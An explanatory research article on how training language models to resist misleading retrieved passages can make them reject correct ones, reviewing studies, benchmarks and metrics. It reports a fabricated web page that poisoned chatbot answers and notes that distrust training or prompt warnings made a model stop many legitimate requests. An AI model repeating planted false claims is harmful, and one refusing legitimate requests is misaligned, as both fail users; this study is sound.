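# How training language models to resist bad retrieved passages can make them ignore correct ones

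## Model memory, retrieved passages and training against noise

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program called the retriever fetches passages from an outside collection, such as Wikipedia, a company's product pages or the open web. It adds them to a language model's input alongside the question, and the model then writes an answer. A model's weights stop changing when training ends and store rare facts poorly, and RAG helps make up for both weaknesses.

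Retrievers sometimes return passages that are irrelevant to the question or false. Developers therefore often use noise-robustness training, which trains models on bad passages until those passages no longer change the models' correct answers. This training can cause overcorrection, in which the model also rejects correct passages, especially those that contradict what it learned earlier. It may then repeat an outdated or wrong answer even though its input contains the right one.

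### Memory, context and conflict

A model's memory, or parametric knowledge, is what it can answer from its weights alone. The weights hold no list of facts to look up, so researchers find out what a model "remembers" with a closed-book test, in which they ask it the question without any passage. Context is the text the model reads with the question, which in RAG is the retrieved passages.

*KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the conflict between a model's memory and a retrieved passage with the question of who the Democratic candidate is in the 2024 US presidential election. A model whose training data ends too early answers Joe Biden. The retriever then supplies a newer passage, which reports that Biden left the race on July 21 and that Kamala Harris became the presumed nominee. The passage also lists possible running mates, including Pete Buttigieg and Mark Kelly. The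 correct answer is Harris. The model may ignore the passage and still answer Biden, an error Zhang and colleagues call contextual ignorance. Or it may pick a wrong name from the passage, such as Kelly, which they call contextual overinclusion.

A conflict is a case in which the passage supports a different answer from the one the model gives without it. Either answer may be right, or both may be wrong. The full term, context-memory conflict, distinguishes it from two related problems that *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also lists: contradictions among passages, and contradictions within the model's memory, where the model gives different answers to different wordings of one question.

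Conflicts between a model's memory and retrieved passages are common, but their frequency depends on the questions. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) compared the answers three older models gave unaided with real documents. The two conflicted on 78% to 82% of questions in NewsQA, which asks about news articles. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they conflicted on 15% to 33%, and the largest model had the fewest conflicts.

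There are four cases, depending on whether the model's memory and the retrieved passage are each right or wrong. The first two rows below are for a hypothetical model with later training data, which already answers "Harris" without a passage.

| Case | Unaided answer | Answer in the passage | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Harris | Harris | Answers Harris |
| Memory right, passage wrong | Harris | Biden (an article from early 2024) | Keeps Harris |
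| Memory wrong, passage right | Biden | Harris | Switches to Harris |
| Both wrong | Biden | Buttigieg (a false report) | Declines, or reports that it cannot settle the question |

In the last case, the model's memory and the retrieved passage may also contain the same wrong answer, for instance when an old model is given an old article. Then there is no conflict between them that could reveal the error.

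### Irrelevant, misleading and counterfactual passages

An irrelevant passage supports no answer to the question, while a misleading passage supports a wrong one. A counterfactual passage is a misleading passage that someone, usually a researcher who wants to create a conflict, has written or edited to support a false answer.

A passage can be true and still mislead a model if it answers a slightly different question. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) treat a passage as a claim with two parts, a scope (which person, place or time it concerns) and a value. The claim is true if the value is right for the scope it states, and it is in scope if that scope is the one the question asks about. In *KnowPO*, Zhang and colleagues give an example of an irrelevant passage, which says that Lyndon Johnson withdrew in 1968 and Hubert Humphrey became the Democratic nominee. For them, the passage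 has no bearing on 2024, and the model should ideally answer from memory. By *MisleadQA*'s definition, it is a true claim about the wrong year, and a model that overlooks the year could answer Humphrey.

Some kinds of bad passage mislead models much more than others. Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 959 multiple-choice questions, counting only the questions each model answered correctly without a passage. A true but out-of-scope passage led the models to choose the wrong answer it suggested in 29.3% of cases, while a false passage supporting the same wrong answer did so in 75.4%. Adding a correct passage lowered the rate to 0.9% for out-of-scope passages and 21.0% for false ones. When the models saw both a false and a correct passage, 38.1% of answers were wrong if the false passage came first, compared with 3.9% if the correct one did.

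Plainly irrelevant passages do less harm than counterfactual ones, so a developer who has taught a model to ignore irrelevant text has solved the easier part of the problem. In *BELIEFRAG* (2026), a RAG system lost only three points of accuracy when irrelevant documents replaced 80% of its passages. With counterfactual passages, the same system gave the false answer on 25% of questions, and competing systems did so on 35% to 41%.

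### Why developers train against noise

Without such training, models tend to repeat what they read. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured this on three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Setiawan replaced the answer in a correct passage with another entity of the same type (the singer Tami Lynn became Anne Archer, for example) and placed the edited passage among four others that lacked the answer. The models could answer or abstain. Of the 2,350 answers they gave, 59.6% repeated the replacement entity, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct.

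These figures are shares of the answers given, not of all questions. The prompts told the models to answer only from the supplied passages, so repeating the planted name was partly a matter of following instructions. The models also had little knowledge of their own to draw on, as they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without any passages. Still, the experiment shows that the models detected missing evidence far more readily than false evidence. When instructed to abstain if the passages were insufficient, they answered at most 1% of the questions when no passage held an answer, and an average of 41.6% when the passages included the edited one.

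Much larger models accept a false statement just as easily when it is the only text supplied. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a single false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false sentence's answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The rate fell to about 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 when the model had already stated its own answer and was then given the sentence as a new source. A user who states something before asking about it probably wants the model to use it, but a retriever puts text in the same place with no guarantee that it is true.

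Deployed chatbots have also repeated false claims from web pages. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page with a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than a day later, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, but Claude was not. The speed suggests that the systems retrieved the page, because developers do not retrain such models overnight. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) also describes the page as a source the systems drew on, and classifies the episode as an incident with actual harm.

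### The ideal rule, and why a model cannot simply apply it

What should the training aim at? Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing “Implicit” Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, whose fine-tuning experiments come later, write the aim as a formula. Let $q$ be the question, $c$ the context, $a$ an answer and $a^*$ the correct answer. A model that is fully robust to its retriever would assign probabilities as follows:

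$$
p_{\text{robust}}(a \mid q, c) =
\begin{cases}
\delta(a - a^*) & \text{if } a^* \in c \\
p(a \mid q) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The first line applies when the correct answer can be derived from the context, in which case the model puts all its probability on that answer. The second line applies to every other context, and there the model behaves exactly as if it had read the question alone. Given the passage about Harris, a model following the rule answers Harris. Given the passage about 1968, it answers as it would have without a passage, which for the older model means Biden. That answer may be wrong, but the rule ensures that a useless passage does no damage. Shen and colleagues considered the more cautious policy of declining to answer when the context is unhelpful, but decided against it because it wastes what the model knows and makes its performance depend on the retriever's.

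To check the condition $a^* \in c$, the model would need to have the correct answer already, in which case it would hardly need the passage. It can only compare its own unaided answer with the answer in the passage, and when they differ, the comparison doesn't show which one is correct. For example, the same two names conflict whether the model has Harris in memory and is given an article about Biden, or has Biden in memory and is given an article about Harris.

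In a hypothetical set of 100 conflicts between a retrieved passage and a model's memory, suppose the passage is right 60 times, the memory 30 times, and neither 10 times. A model that always follows the passage gets 60 right, and one that always follows its memory gets 30. A model that always chose the correct answer when either had it would get 90. To get more than 60, a model has to judge which answer is right from indirect and potentially misleading signs, such as the passage's date, its source, its agreement with other passages, or how strongly the model's weights favor the remembered answer.

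Models often fail even at the easier task of judging whether a passage is about the right thing. Wang and colleagues asked six models whether an out-of-scope passage applied to the question, and the models identified the mismatch only 62.4% of the time, although every passage stated its scope. Even on questions where a model identified the mismatch, it chose the wrong answer suggested by the passage in 20.3% of cases when given that passage alone. The models judged and answered in separate requests, so a model may have identified the mismatch when judging the passage but missed it when answering.

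### Two standards of a right answer

Researchers grade models in a conflict by two different standards, and they do not always make clear which one they mean.

Under the first view, the model should follow any passage that answers the question, whether or not the answer is true. *KnowPO* takes this view and says the model should use its memory only when no passage supplies an answer. This is useful because someone who asks what a contract says wants its actual terms, however unusual, and a company that corrects its manual wants the model's answers to change with it.

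The second standard is that the model should give the true answer, whatever its source. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, a training method that rewards correct answers and is meant to make the model return to its memory when the context is wrong.

The two standards conflict when the passage is false. If the model's memory holds Harris and an old article supports Biden, a model that answers Biden passes under the first standard and fails under the second. Wang and colleagues instructed models to answer only from applicable context and not to correct it from outside knowledge. When the input contained only a false passage, following the instruction meant giving the false answer, which the models did 69.4% of the time. That figure is a compliance rate under the first standard and an error rate under the second.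 *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares two training methods with opposite aims for handling conflicts between context and memory. Trustworthy-Alignment trains a model to prefer the answer of a counterfactual passage over its own, while Knowledgeable-R1 trains it to fall back on memory when the passage misleads.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) argue in *Task Matters* that the appropriate standard depends on the task. They gave models the same conflicts between memory and passage under different instructions. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, a plausible contradicting passage cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. When it had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage that contradicted its memory than with one that agreed. The same model can therefore rely too much on a passage in one task and too little in another.

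The two standards agree in the case relevant to overcorrection, where the model's memory is wrong and the retrieved passage is right. Under both, the model should answer Harris rather than Biden.

### Overcorrection and its opposite

Overcorrection occurs when training a model to resist noisy passages makes it worse at using correct ones, especially those that contradict its memory. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* uses the word for a similar concern and gives the example of a country that has moved its capital. The model should answer with the new city given in the passage rather than the old one in its memory, because the passage is more recent.

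The opposite fault is accepting every passage, which the same work calls context dominance. Noise-robustness training is meant to correct this fault, but a test designed for either fault can miss the other. A model that ignores all context gets a perfect score for resistance if testers supply only false passages, and a model that copies whatever it reads gets a perfect score for using evidence if they supply only correct ones. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) make the first of these points in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, about benchmarks that contrast clean questions only with misleading ones. *BeliefScope* (2026), a study of how models revise their answers, notes, "Changing less and updating better are not the same behavior."

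*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026), a clinical study, tested models on 800 questions. Models received valid corrective evidence when their first answer was wrong, and pressure without evidence when it was right. Those that accepted corrections more readily tended to give way under pressure more often, and models optimised for firmness could become harder to correct. The study tested persuasion rather than retrieved noise, but the trade-off has the same form.

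A model may reject correct evidence for reasons other than overcorrection. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 of the current date, and the model dismissed real news articles and screenshots as fake. According to Storyboard18, Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool, and the model accepted the date once he did. The model's memory had overridden correct context, but nothing in the account links this to training against noise. Establishing that link would require comparing the same model before and after such training, on questions where its memory is wrong and the passage is right.

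## How training on bad passages can teach a model to distrust all passages

A model can overcorrect when its training data leave out questions that it gets wrong from memory. To teach a model to resist misleading passages, a developer needs examples in which a passage turns a right answer into a wrong one, so the developer starts with questions the model already answers correctly without a passage. The model can then get every example right by answering from memory, without judging any of the passages.

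### How the data create a shortcut

Sun and colleagues built data of this kind for two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They added a misleading text, such as a false answer key or search snippet, to each of 5,000 questions and looked for questions that a model answered correctly without the added text but incorrectly with it. Each training example has the question and the misleading text as input and a correct answer as the target. For Qwen3-4B they kept 1,393 questions, and for 1,311 of them the target was the model's own correct answer to the question alone.

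Selecting questions this way makes sense because if the model couldn't answer a question without the passage, a wrong answer doesn't show that the passage misled it. Training a model on questions whose answers are in neither the passage nor its weights can also teach it to hallucinate, since it can only match the target by guessing. To avoid this, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, dropped simple questions that code-davinci-002, a larger model than the one they were training, could not answer.

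A model can learn either of two rules from the selected examples. It can judge each passage and reject it because it is false, or it can ignore all passages and answer from memory. Both rules give the target answer every time, so they get the same training score. Ignoring passages is probably easier to learn, because it doesn't require knowing what makes a passage reliable.

In these examples, every passage that contradicts the model's memory is false, so the model can also learn to treat any contradiction as a sign of falsehood. An older model that has learned this will also reject the correct report that Harris had replaced Biden, because it contradicts the model's memory.

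Training on irrelevant passages doesn't teach this lesson, because they contradict nothing. But a model can still fit these examples by ignoring every passage, and too many of them can have a similar effect. In *KnowPO*, Zhang and colleagues varied the balance between examples that taught a model to use a conflicting passage and examples that taught it to ignore an irrelevant one. As the share of irrelevant-passage examples grew, the model resisted irrelevant passages better but used conflicting ones less.

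### An illustration with 1,000 questions

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly from memory, and the retrieved passages support the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the model's memory is right. The table shows how many questions fall into each of the four cases, and how many the model would answer correctly under each of three simple rules.

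| Case | Questions | Always follow the passage | Always follow memory | Choose perfectly between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 540 | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Memory right, passage wrong | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Memory wrong, passage right | 360 | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 600 | 960 |

Noise-robustness training is meant to help the model correctly answer the 60 questions on which a false passage would override a correct memory. At best, it raises the score from 900 to 960. If the model instead learns to ignore all passages, its score falls to 600.

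Now suppose the developer trains only on the 600 questions that memory gets right, and gives each one a misleading passage. A model that always follows the passage scores 0 on this set, while one that always follows memory scores 600, the same as a model that always chooses correctly between them. The set leaves out the 360 questions on which distrusting the passage would lower the score, so training never penalizes distrust.

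Selecting the questions also changes which is usually right when the passage and the model conflict. In the training set, the passage is wrong in every conflict. In the full set, there are at most 460 conflicts, and the passage is right in 360 of them, or at least 78%. The model therefore learns to reject passages that contradict it, even though most such passages in the full set are correct.

A model that overcorrects a little can still be more accurate than one that follows every passage. If training recovers all 60 questions, the model can lose up to 60 of the 360, or one in six, before it does worse. The effect of overcorrection also depends on the retriever. If only 60% of the passages were right, each of the two middle cases would contain 240 questions, and a model that ignored every passage would do as well as one that followed them all.

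### What changes when the data include corrections

Adding correct passages to the training data does not stop a model from learning to ignore all passages if the developer adds them only to questions the model can already answer. The model can answer those questions correctly from memory without using the passage. The remedy proposed by Sun and colleagues partly has this problem. It shows the model the same questions with misleading, correct and irrelevant text, and with no added text. They argue that the correct texts penalize blanket distrust. But the target answer is the same in all four versions, and for Qwen3-4B it was nearly always one the model had written unaided, so a model that ignored the added text would also satisfy the objective. In practice, both of their models used correct text at least as well after this training as before.

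Training penalizes distrust only on examples where the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right. If the data contain equal numbers of conflicts where the memory is right and where the passage is right, the model cannot tell from the conflict alone which one is wrong. To do better than chance, it needs other cues, such as the passage's source, date or coherence. But if the developer in the illustration used all 360 corrections and only the 60 false passages, a model that sided with the passage in every conflict would be right 86% of the time, and training would push it toward believing whatever it reads.

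The cues also have to be in the text. When a researcher makes a false passage by swapping one name for another, as Setiawan did, the source, date and style stay the same, so the model can judge the passage only by its own knowledge. Even when the cues are there, models may not readily use them. Setiawan cites work by Wan and colleagues, who found that models select evidence by relevance rather than credibility.

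The clearest comparison of one-sided and balanced training data comes from conversations rather than retrieval. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two language models argue about trivia questions, then used the dialogues to make examples of a model resisting a wrong argument and of a model accepting a right one. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B switched to the correct answer in 59.2% of the cases where it was wrong and its partner was right. This fell to 19.4% after training on resistance alone, but was 60.2% after training on equal numbers of both kinds of example. The model trained on both kinds also resisted wrong arguments more often than the one trained only to resist (61.7% against 54.7%).

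Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined how the balanced model decided whether to switch to its partner's answer. The probabilities it assigned to its own answer and its partner's predicted the decision with about 96% accuracy. How confident each side sounded did not significantly improve the prediction. The model had learned to compare the plausibility of the two answers, which works well for trivia but could fail for facts that have changed since its training. For example, an older model may find Biden a far more plausible nominee than Harris.

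A model can become more likely to revise its wrong answers if its training data include passages that correct them. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* reports that fine-tuning models to answer from real documents made them less likely to keep their original wrong answers. Yoran and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on top-ranked, low-ranked and random passages in equal shares, and it still benefited from good ones, answering 45.7% of questions correctly with the top search result and 34.1% without retrieval. Because they had selected questions with a much larger model, their data probably included many that Llama-2-13B could answer only with the passage's help.

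One-sided training also doesn't always cause overcorrection. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a correct answer when a user suggested a wrong one and asked if the model was sure. They then tested whether a reference note could correct the models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of wrong answers corrected fell by 53.7 percentage points on EX-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and by 18.3 points on AQuA, a set of math problems. The share barely changed on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and rose by 9.6 points on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The users' objections contained no evidence, so a model could in principle learn to distinguish them from a reference note.

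On AQuA, the loss grew from 18.3 to 53.2 points when the same note began with "I think", as the objections in training did. This suggests that the model had partly learned to distrust that wording, although it showed no such gap on the other datasets.

Balanced data helped here too, but did not remove the trade-off. When Ma and colleagues added examples of models correcting themselves on good evidence, the 53.7-point loss on EX-FEVER became a 0.9-point gain, and the model still gave in to users less often than before training. Across four models and four datasets, however, this joint training failed to improve both behaviors in 7 of 16 cases. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same neurons and attention heads (which carry information between words) drive both yielding to pressure and updating on evidence. Training may therefore lower a model's reliance on all input more easily than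 it makes the model selective.

Methods without retraining have the same problem, so gaps in training data cannot fully explain it. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of changing how models use context. One of them, adaptive contrastive decoding, doesn't change the model's weights but combines its predictions with and without the passage as it writes. This made models better at ignoring irrelevant passages but worse at following conflicting ones.

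### Discounting, ignoring and doing worse

A model that has become too distrustful can fail in three ways, which testers can tell apart by comparing its accuracy with a correct passage and without one. It can discount the passage, so that the passage still helps, but less than it did before training. It can ignore the passage, so that its accuracy is the same in both cases. Or it can do worse with the passage than without it.

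Sun and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on 1,000 questions before and after several kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained it to reproduce the target answers for all four versions of each question. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, used only the misleading versions. On-policy self-distillation trained the model on its own outputs with diagnostic feedback.

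| Training | No added text | Correct text | Irrelevant text | Effect of correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 78.5% | 69.3% | +9.0 points |
| SFT | 67.5% | 73.5% | 68.7% | +6.0 points |
| DPO on misleading text only | 70.9% | 56.4% | 70.6% | −14.5 points |
| On-policy self-distillation | 63.0% | 73.7% | 63.7% | +10.7 points |

After SFT, the model appears to discount correct text slightly. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.5 points, so much of the difference could be noise. The difference after DPO is far too large to be noise. On at least 145 of the 1,000 questions, the DPO model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after reading a text that supported the right answer.

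The model likely learned to avoid whatever answer the added text suggested. Ignoring the text cannot explain such a result, because it would leave accuracy unchanged. Avoiding the suggested answer also fits misleading-only data perfectly, since that answer is always wrong there. In the 1,000-question illustration, a model that followed this rule would wrongly answer all 540 questions on which memory and passage agree on the right answer.

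### Ruling out general damage

If a model becomes less accurate with correct passages after fine-tuning, it may have learned to distrust them, or it may have become worse at answering questions in general. The second is possible because fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for many purposes. Testing the model with no passage and with an irrelevant one can separate these explanations. Without a passage there is nothing to distrust, so a drop in accuracy there points to lost knowledge or skill. An irrelevant passage adds text but no evidence, so a drop there suggests that the model handles longer or distracting inputs less well. If accuracy falls only with correct passages, distrust is the better explanation.

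By this test, self-distillation caused general damage to Llama-3.2-3B. Its accuracy fell by about five or six points in all three conditions, and correct text helped it as much as before. Misleading-only DPO instead lowered accuracy by 22.1 points with correct text and raised it slightly in the other two conditions.

The same DPO method had no such effect on Qwen3-4B, which lost 2.8 points with no added text and 2.7 with correct text. But before training, that model had answered 94.5% of the questions correctly without added text. It needed the text for few questions, so the test was unlikely to detect a reluctance to accept corrections.

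A model's unaided accuracy helps show how much of its resistance to correction in conversation comes from general damage. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B's unaided accuracy on EX-FEVER fell by 7.1 points, far too little to account for a 53.7-point fall in accepted corrections. In Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' experiment, resistance-only training cut Llama-3.1-70B's acceptance of correct arguments from 61.5% to 13.7%, but its accuracy before anyone challenged it also fell, from 73.1% to an average of 43.9%. Some training runs produced models that refused to answer, so general damage caused part of the apparent resistance.

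Even when both control scores hold steady, a model may have become worse at finding an answer in a text, which neither control requires. Testers can check this by asking the model what the passage says rather than what is true. If it reports the passage's answer correctly but doesn't use that answer when asked what is true, it can find the answer but is disregarding it.

Another safeguard is to train a second copy of the model for just as long without any bad examples, because ordinary instruction tuning can also reduce reliance on context. Quirks of the training pairs, such as preferred answers that are longer than rejected ones, can also make a model rely more on its memory. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Beyond Belief*, where they trained two models to refuse requests based on false notices, such as fake payment demands, and to carry out genuine ones. When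 the models rated each message's credibility before acting, the training made both act on fewer real-world false messages. The two models differed in how many legitimate requests they stopped carrying out because of the training.

Kanaan and colleagues also produced distrust without training, which rules out damage to the weights as the cause. A simple warning in the prompt cut the share of false notices that Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of legitimate requests the model completed from 89% to 48%.

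## Measuring whether a model still accepts correct passages that contradict its memory

In many robustness tests, researchers ask a model each question twice, once alone and once with a misleading passage, and count how many right answers become wrong. A model that ignores every passage gets the same perfect score as one that judges every passage correctly. Adding more or harder misleading passages won't distinguish the two, so the test also needs correct passages that contradict the model's memory.

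### MIST and its four versions of each question

MIST (Misleading Signal Testbed), which Sun and colleagues released in August 2026, includes correct passages that contradict a model's memory. They used its 1,000 questions to compare differently trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B. They adapted 800 of the questions from existing math, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. Their annotators wrote the other 200, which include longer tasks such as interpreting a workplace policy.

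Each question comes in four versions. The clean version has no added text, and the other three add a misleading, correct or irrelevant text, one kind per version. The added texts resemble forum replies, search snippets, lecture notes or answer keys. For each question, the misleading and correct texts have the same style, kind of source and roughly the same level of confidence, so a model can't tell them apart by appearance.

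The main measure, SC2W, is the share of the model's correct answers to clean questions that the misleading text turns wrong:

$$
\text{SC2W} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{I}[a_i^{\text{clean}} = 1 \wedge a_i^{\text{mis}} = 0]}{\sum_i \mathbb{I}[a_i^{\text{clean}} = 1]}
$$

Here $a_i^{\text{clean}}$ is 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly without added text and 0 if it doesn't, and $a_i^{\text{mis}}$ is the same for the misleading version. $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the number of questions the model gets right without added text, and the numerator is how many of those it gets wrong when the misleading text is added.

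Across 23 models, misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points. Among the large commercial models, GPT-5.5 lost the least, falling from 96.0% to 86.1%, with an SC2W of 10.5%. Seed 1.8 fell from 93.3% to 56.7%, with an SC2W of 39.7%.

Average accuracy can hide much of the damage. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, lost only 7.2 points (from 39.5% to 32.3%), yet its SC2W was 50.1%. Misleading text turned about 198 of its 395 right answers wrong, but the net loss was smaller because about 126 wrong answers turned right. Misleading text gives a model no reason to make such corrections, so many of this model's answers were probably guesses that changed from one prompt to the next. For weak models, SC2W counts some of these unstable guesses along with answers lost to the misleading text. Testers can estimate how many are unstable guesses by calculating the same rate with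 irrelevant text.

### The acceptance rate, and how averages hide it

SC2W covers only questions that the model answers correctly by itself. Overcorrection shows up on the others, where the model is wrong and a passage could put it right. The acceptance rate is the share of those questions that the model answers correctly when given a correct passage:

$$
A = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{I}[a_i^{\text{clean}} = 0 \wedge a_i^{\text{cor}} = 1]}{\sum_i \mathbb{I}[a_i^{\text{clean}} = 0]}
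$$

Researchers more often report a model's accuracy with correct passages over all questions. If $k$ is the model's unaided accuracy and $r$ is the share of its right answers that stay right when it reads a correct passage, then

$$
\text{accuracy with correct passages} = k\,r + (1-k)\,A .
$$

The more questions a model answers correctly without a passage, the less its acceptance rate counts in this average. Qwen3-4B answers 94.5% of MIST questions correctly on its own, which leaves only about 55 for testing whether it learns from a correct text. Its acceptance rate therefore has a weight of 5.5% in the average.

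With correct text, Qwen3-4B scored 98.1%. At least 36 of the 55 wrong answers must have become correct to produce that score, so the model accepted between 65% and 100% of the corrections. If it had rejected every correction while keeping all its right answers, it would still have scored 94.5%. If training cut its acceptance rate from 80% to 60%, the average would fall by 1.1 points. Sun and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.4 to 0.7 points for individual scores of this kind, so such a loss could easily be mistaken for noise.

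Reporting the acceptance rate directly helps, but 55 questions are too few. If the true rate is 80%, sampling error can move the measured rate by about 11 points in either direction, compared with 3.5 points for 500 questions. The sample shrinks further as models improve, because they get fewer questions wrong unaided. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets only 31 MIST questions wrong, while Llama-3.2-3B gets 305 wrong and is much better suited to this test.

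Testers can find enough questions where the model's memory is wrong by first asking many questions without passages and keeping those it answers incorrectly. They should use the same questions before and after training, because training changes which ones the model gets wrong, and the remaining errors may be harder to correct. They also need to account for lucky guesses. If 10% of wrong answers become correct when the model reads an irrelevant passage, an acceptance rate of 10% with correct passages is no evidence that the model used them.

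Even with more questions, MIST would only indirectly test whether models accept updates. The annotators excluded questions whose answers change over time, so most corrections concern mistakes in reasoning or stable facts. A model can check a hint about a math problem by solving it again, but it can't determine by reasoning alone that Harris has replaced Biden.

### Following a conflicting passage is not always right

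In *KnowPO*, Zhang and colleagues use two measures that cover conflicts with memory. Adherence, $R_{Ad}$, is the share of answers that match the passage when it contradicts the model's memory. Robustness, $R_{Ro}$, is the share that match the answer the model gives without passages when all the passages are irrelevant. Comparing the two scores reveals a model that ignores every passage, because it does well on $R_{Ro}$ and badly on $R_{Ad}$.

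However, neither measure depends on which answer is true. Zhang and colleagues take the conflicting answer either from the real document or from GPT-4, which they tell to invent a plausible false one, and they count both kinds in $R_{Ad}$. On two of their test sets, RGB and KNOT, all the conflicting answers are false. A model's $R_{Ad}$ will therefore fall whether it learns to recognize false passages or begins to reject true ones.

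Suppose a test has 50 true and 50 false passages, all of which contradict the model's memory. One model follows all the true passages and 20 of the false ones. Another follows 35 of each. Both have an $R_{Ad}$ of 70%, but the first accepts every true passage, while the second rejects 30% of them and shows no ability to tell true passages from false ones. $R_{Ro}$ has a similar limitation, because a model gets credit for keeping its unaided answer even when that answer is wrong.

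Splitting the results by the four cases removes the ambiguity. *ClashEval* (2024) does this for the two cases where exactly one source is right, and the table gives its figures for four older models. The rows for each case don't add up to 100% because the models sometimes gave a third answer.

| Model | Only passage right: follows passage | Only passage right: keeps memory | Only memory right: keeps memory | Only memory right: follows passage |
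|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 4.2% | 58.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 4.1% | 32.7% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0% | 7.4% | 38.8% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3 | 79.3% | 4.1% | 20.8% | 52.9% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct passages equally often, although Claude Opus was far better at resisting false ones. One model can therefore resist false passages better than another without accepting fewer correct ones. This comparison does not show whether training can improve one of these abilities in a given model without weakening the other.

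The table also shows why testers should record what a model answers when it doesn't follow a correct passage. Llama-3 had the lowest acceptance rate of the four but kept its own wrong answer no more often than GPT-4o did. In about 17% of cases, it gave neither that answer nor the passage's, which suggests trouble reading the passage or composing a reply more than reliance on its memory.

The other two cases are also useful. When memory and passage are both right, a drop in accuracy can show that a model avoids whatever answer the passage suggests, as Llama-3.2-3B seemed to do after preference training on only misleading passages. When both are wrong, testers can see whether the model declines to answer or picks one of the two wrong answers.

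### Tests with false passages

Many standard tests of context use contain only false passages. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced one such test, ConFiQA, in *Context-DPO*. It has 18,000 questions in three equal parts. They chose facts about popular entities so that models would remember them well, had GPT-4 write passages stating those facts, and then replaced the answer with another entity of the same type. According to the passages in one example, the footballer Bobby Moore is American and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić. When asked who leads Moore's country, a model is expected to answer Komšić.

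ConFiQA's measures are $P_c$, how often the model gives the passage's false answer, and $P_o$, how often it gives the true one. Bi and colleagues combine them into a "reluctance" score:

$$
M_R = \frac{P_o}{P_c + P_o}
$$

A lower score is better on this measure. On the single-fact questions, GPT-4o scored worst, at 82.5%, because it gave the true answer 56.7% of the time and the false one 12.1%. Llama-2-7B scored best, at 29.4%, with 25.6% true answers and 61.5% false ones. Bi and colleagues conclude that more advanced models tend to be less faithful to context. If the models are ranked by the truth of their answers instead, the order reverses and GPT-4o ranks first of the eight tested.

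*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) pairs about 1,000 grade-school science questions with long passages that argue for a wrong answer. For example, one question asks why a branch floats, and its passage claims that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time when it had one. People found the passage's answer in 95% of a sample, so the passages were clear. The prompt told the models to use only the information in the context, so GPT-4o failed to follow instructions when it answered differently. But this doesn't show that GPT-4o would reject a correct report of something new, since a model could reasonably doubt that wood is magnetic and still believe that a country has a new president.

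This limitation affects much of the field. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) builds its benchmark from five public datasets, including ConFiQA. At least four of them use passages that researchers wrote or edited to support wrong answers.

The way researchers construct a false passage also affects how often a model appears to keep its own answer. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier studies with seemingly opposite results. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, and models kept their own answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written for the purpose, and models adopted the new answers about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to details left over from the original passages, which make the swapped names look out of place. ConFiQA's passages may contain similar clues, since they keep accurate descriptions of the people and places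 around the edited fact.

ConFiQA's choice of famous entities probably affects models' scores too. In Jeripity Venkata's own experiment, Llama 4 Maverick stated its answer and then read a sentence that contradicted it. The model followed the sentence for 84.6% of obscure facts but only 53.8% of well-known ones. A model's score on a conflict test therefore depends partly on how famous the test's subjects are.

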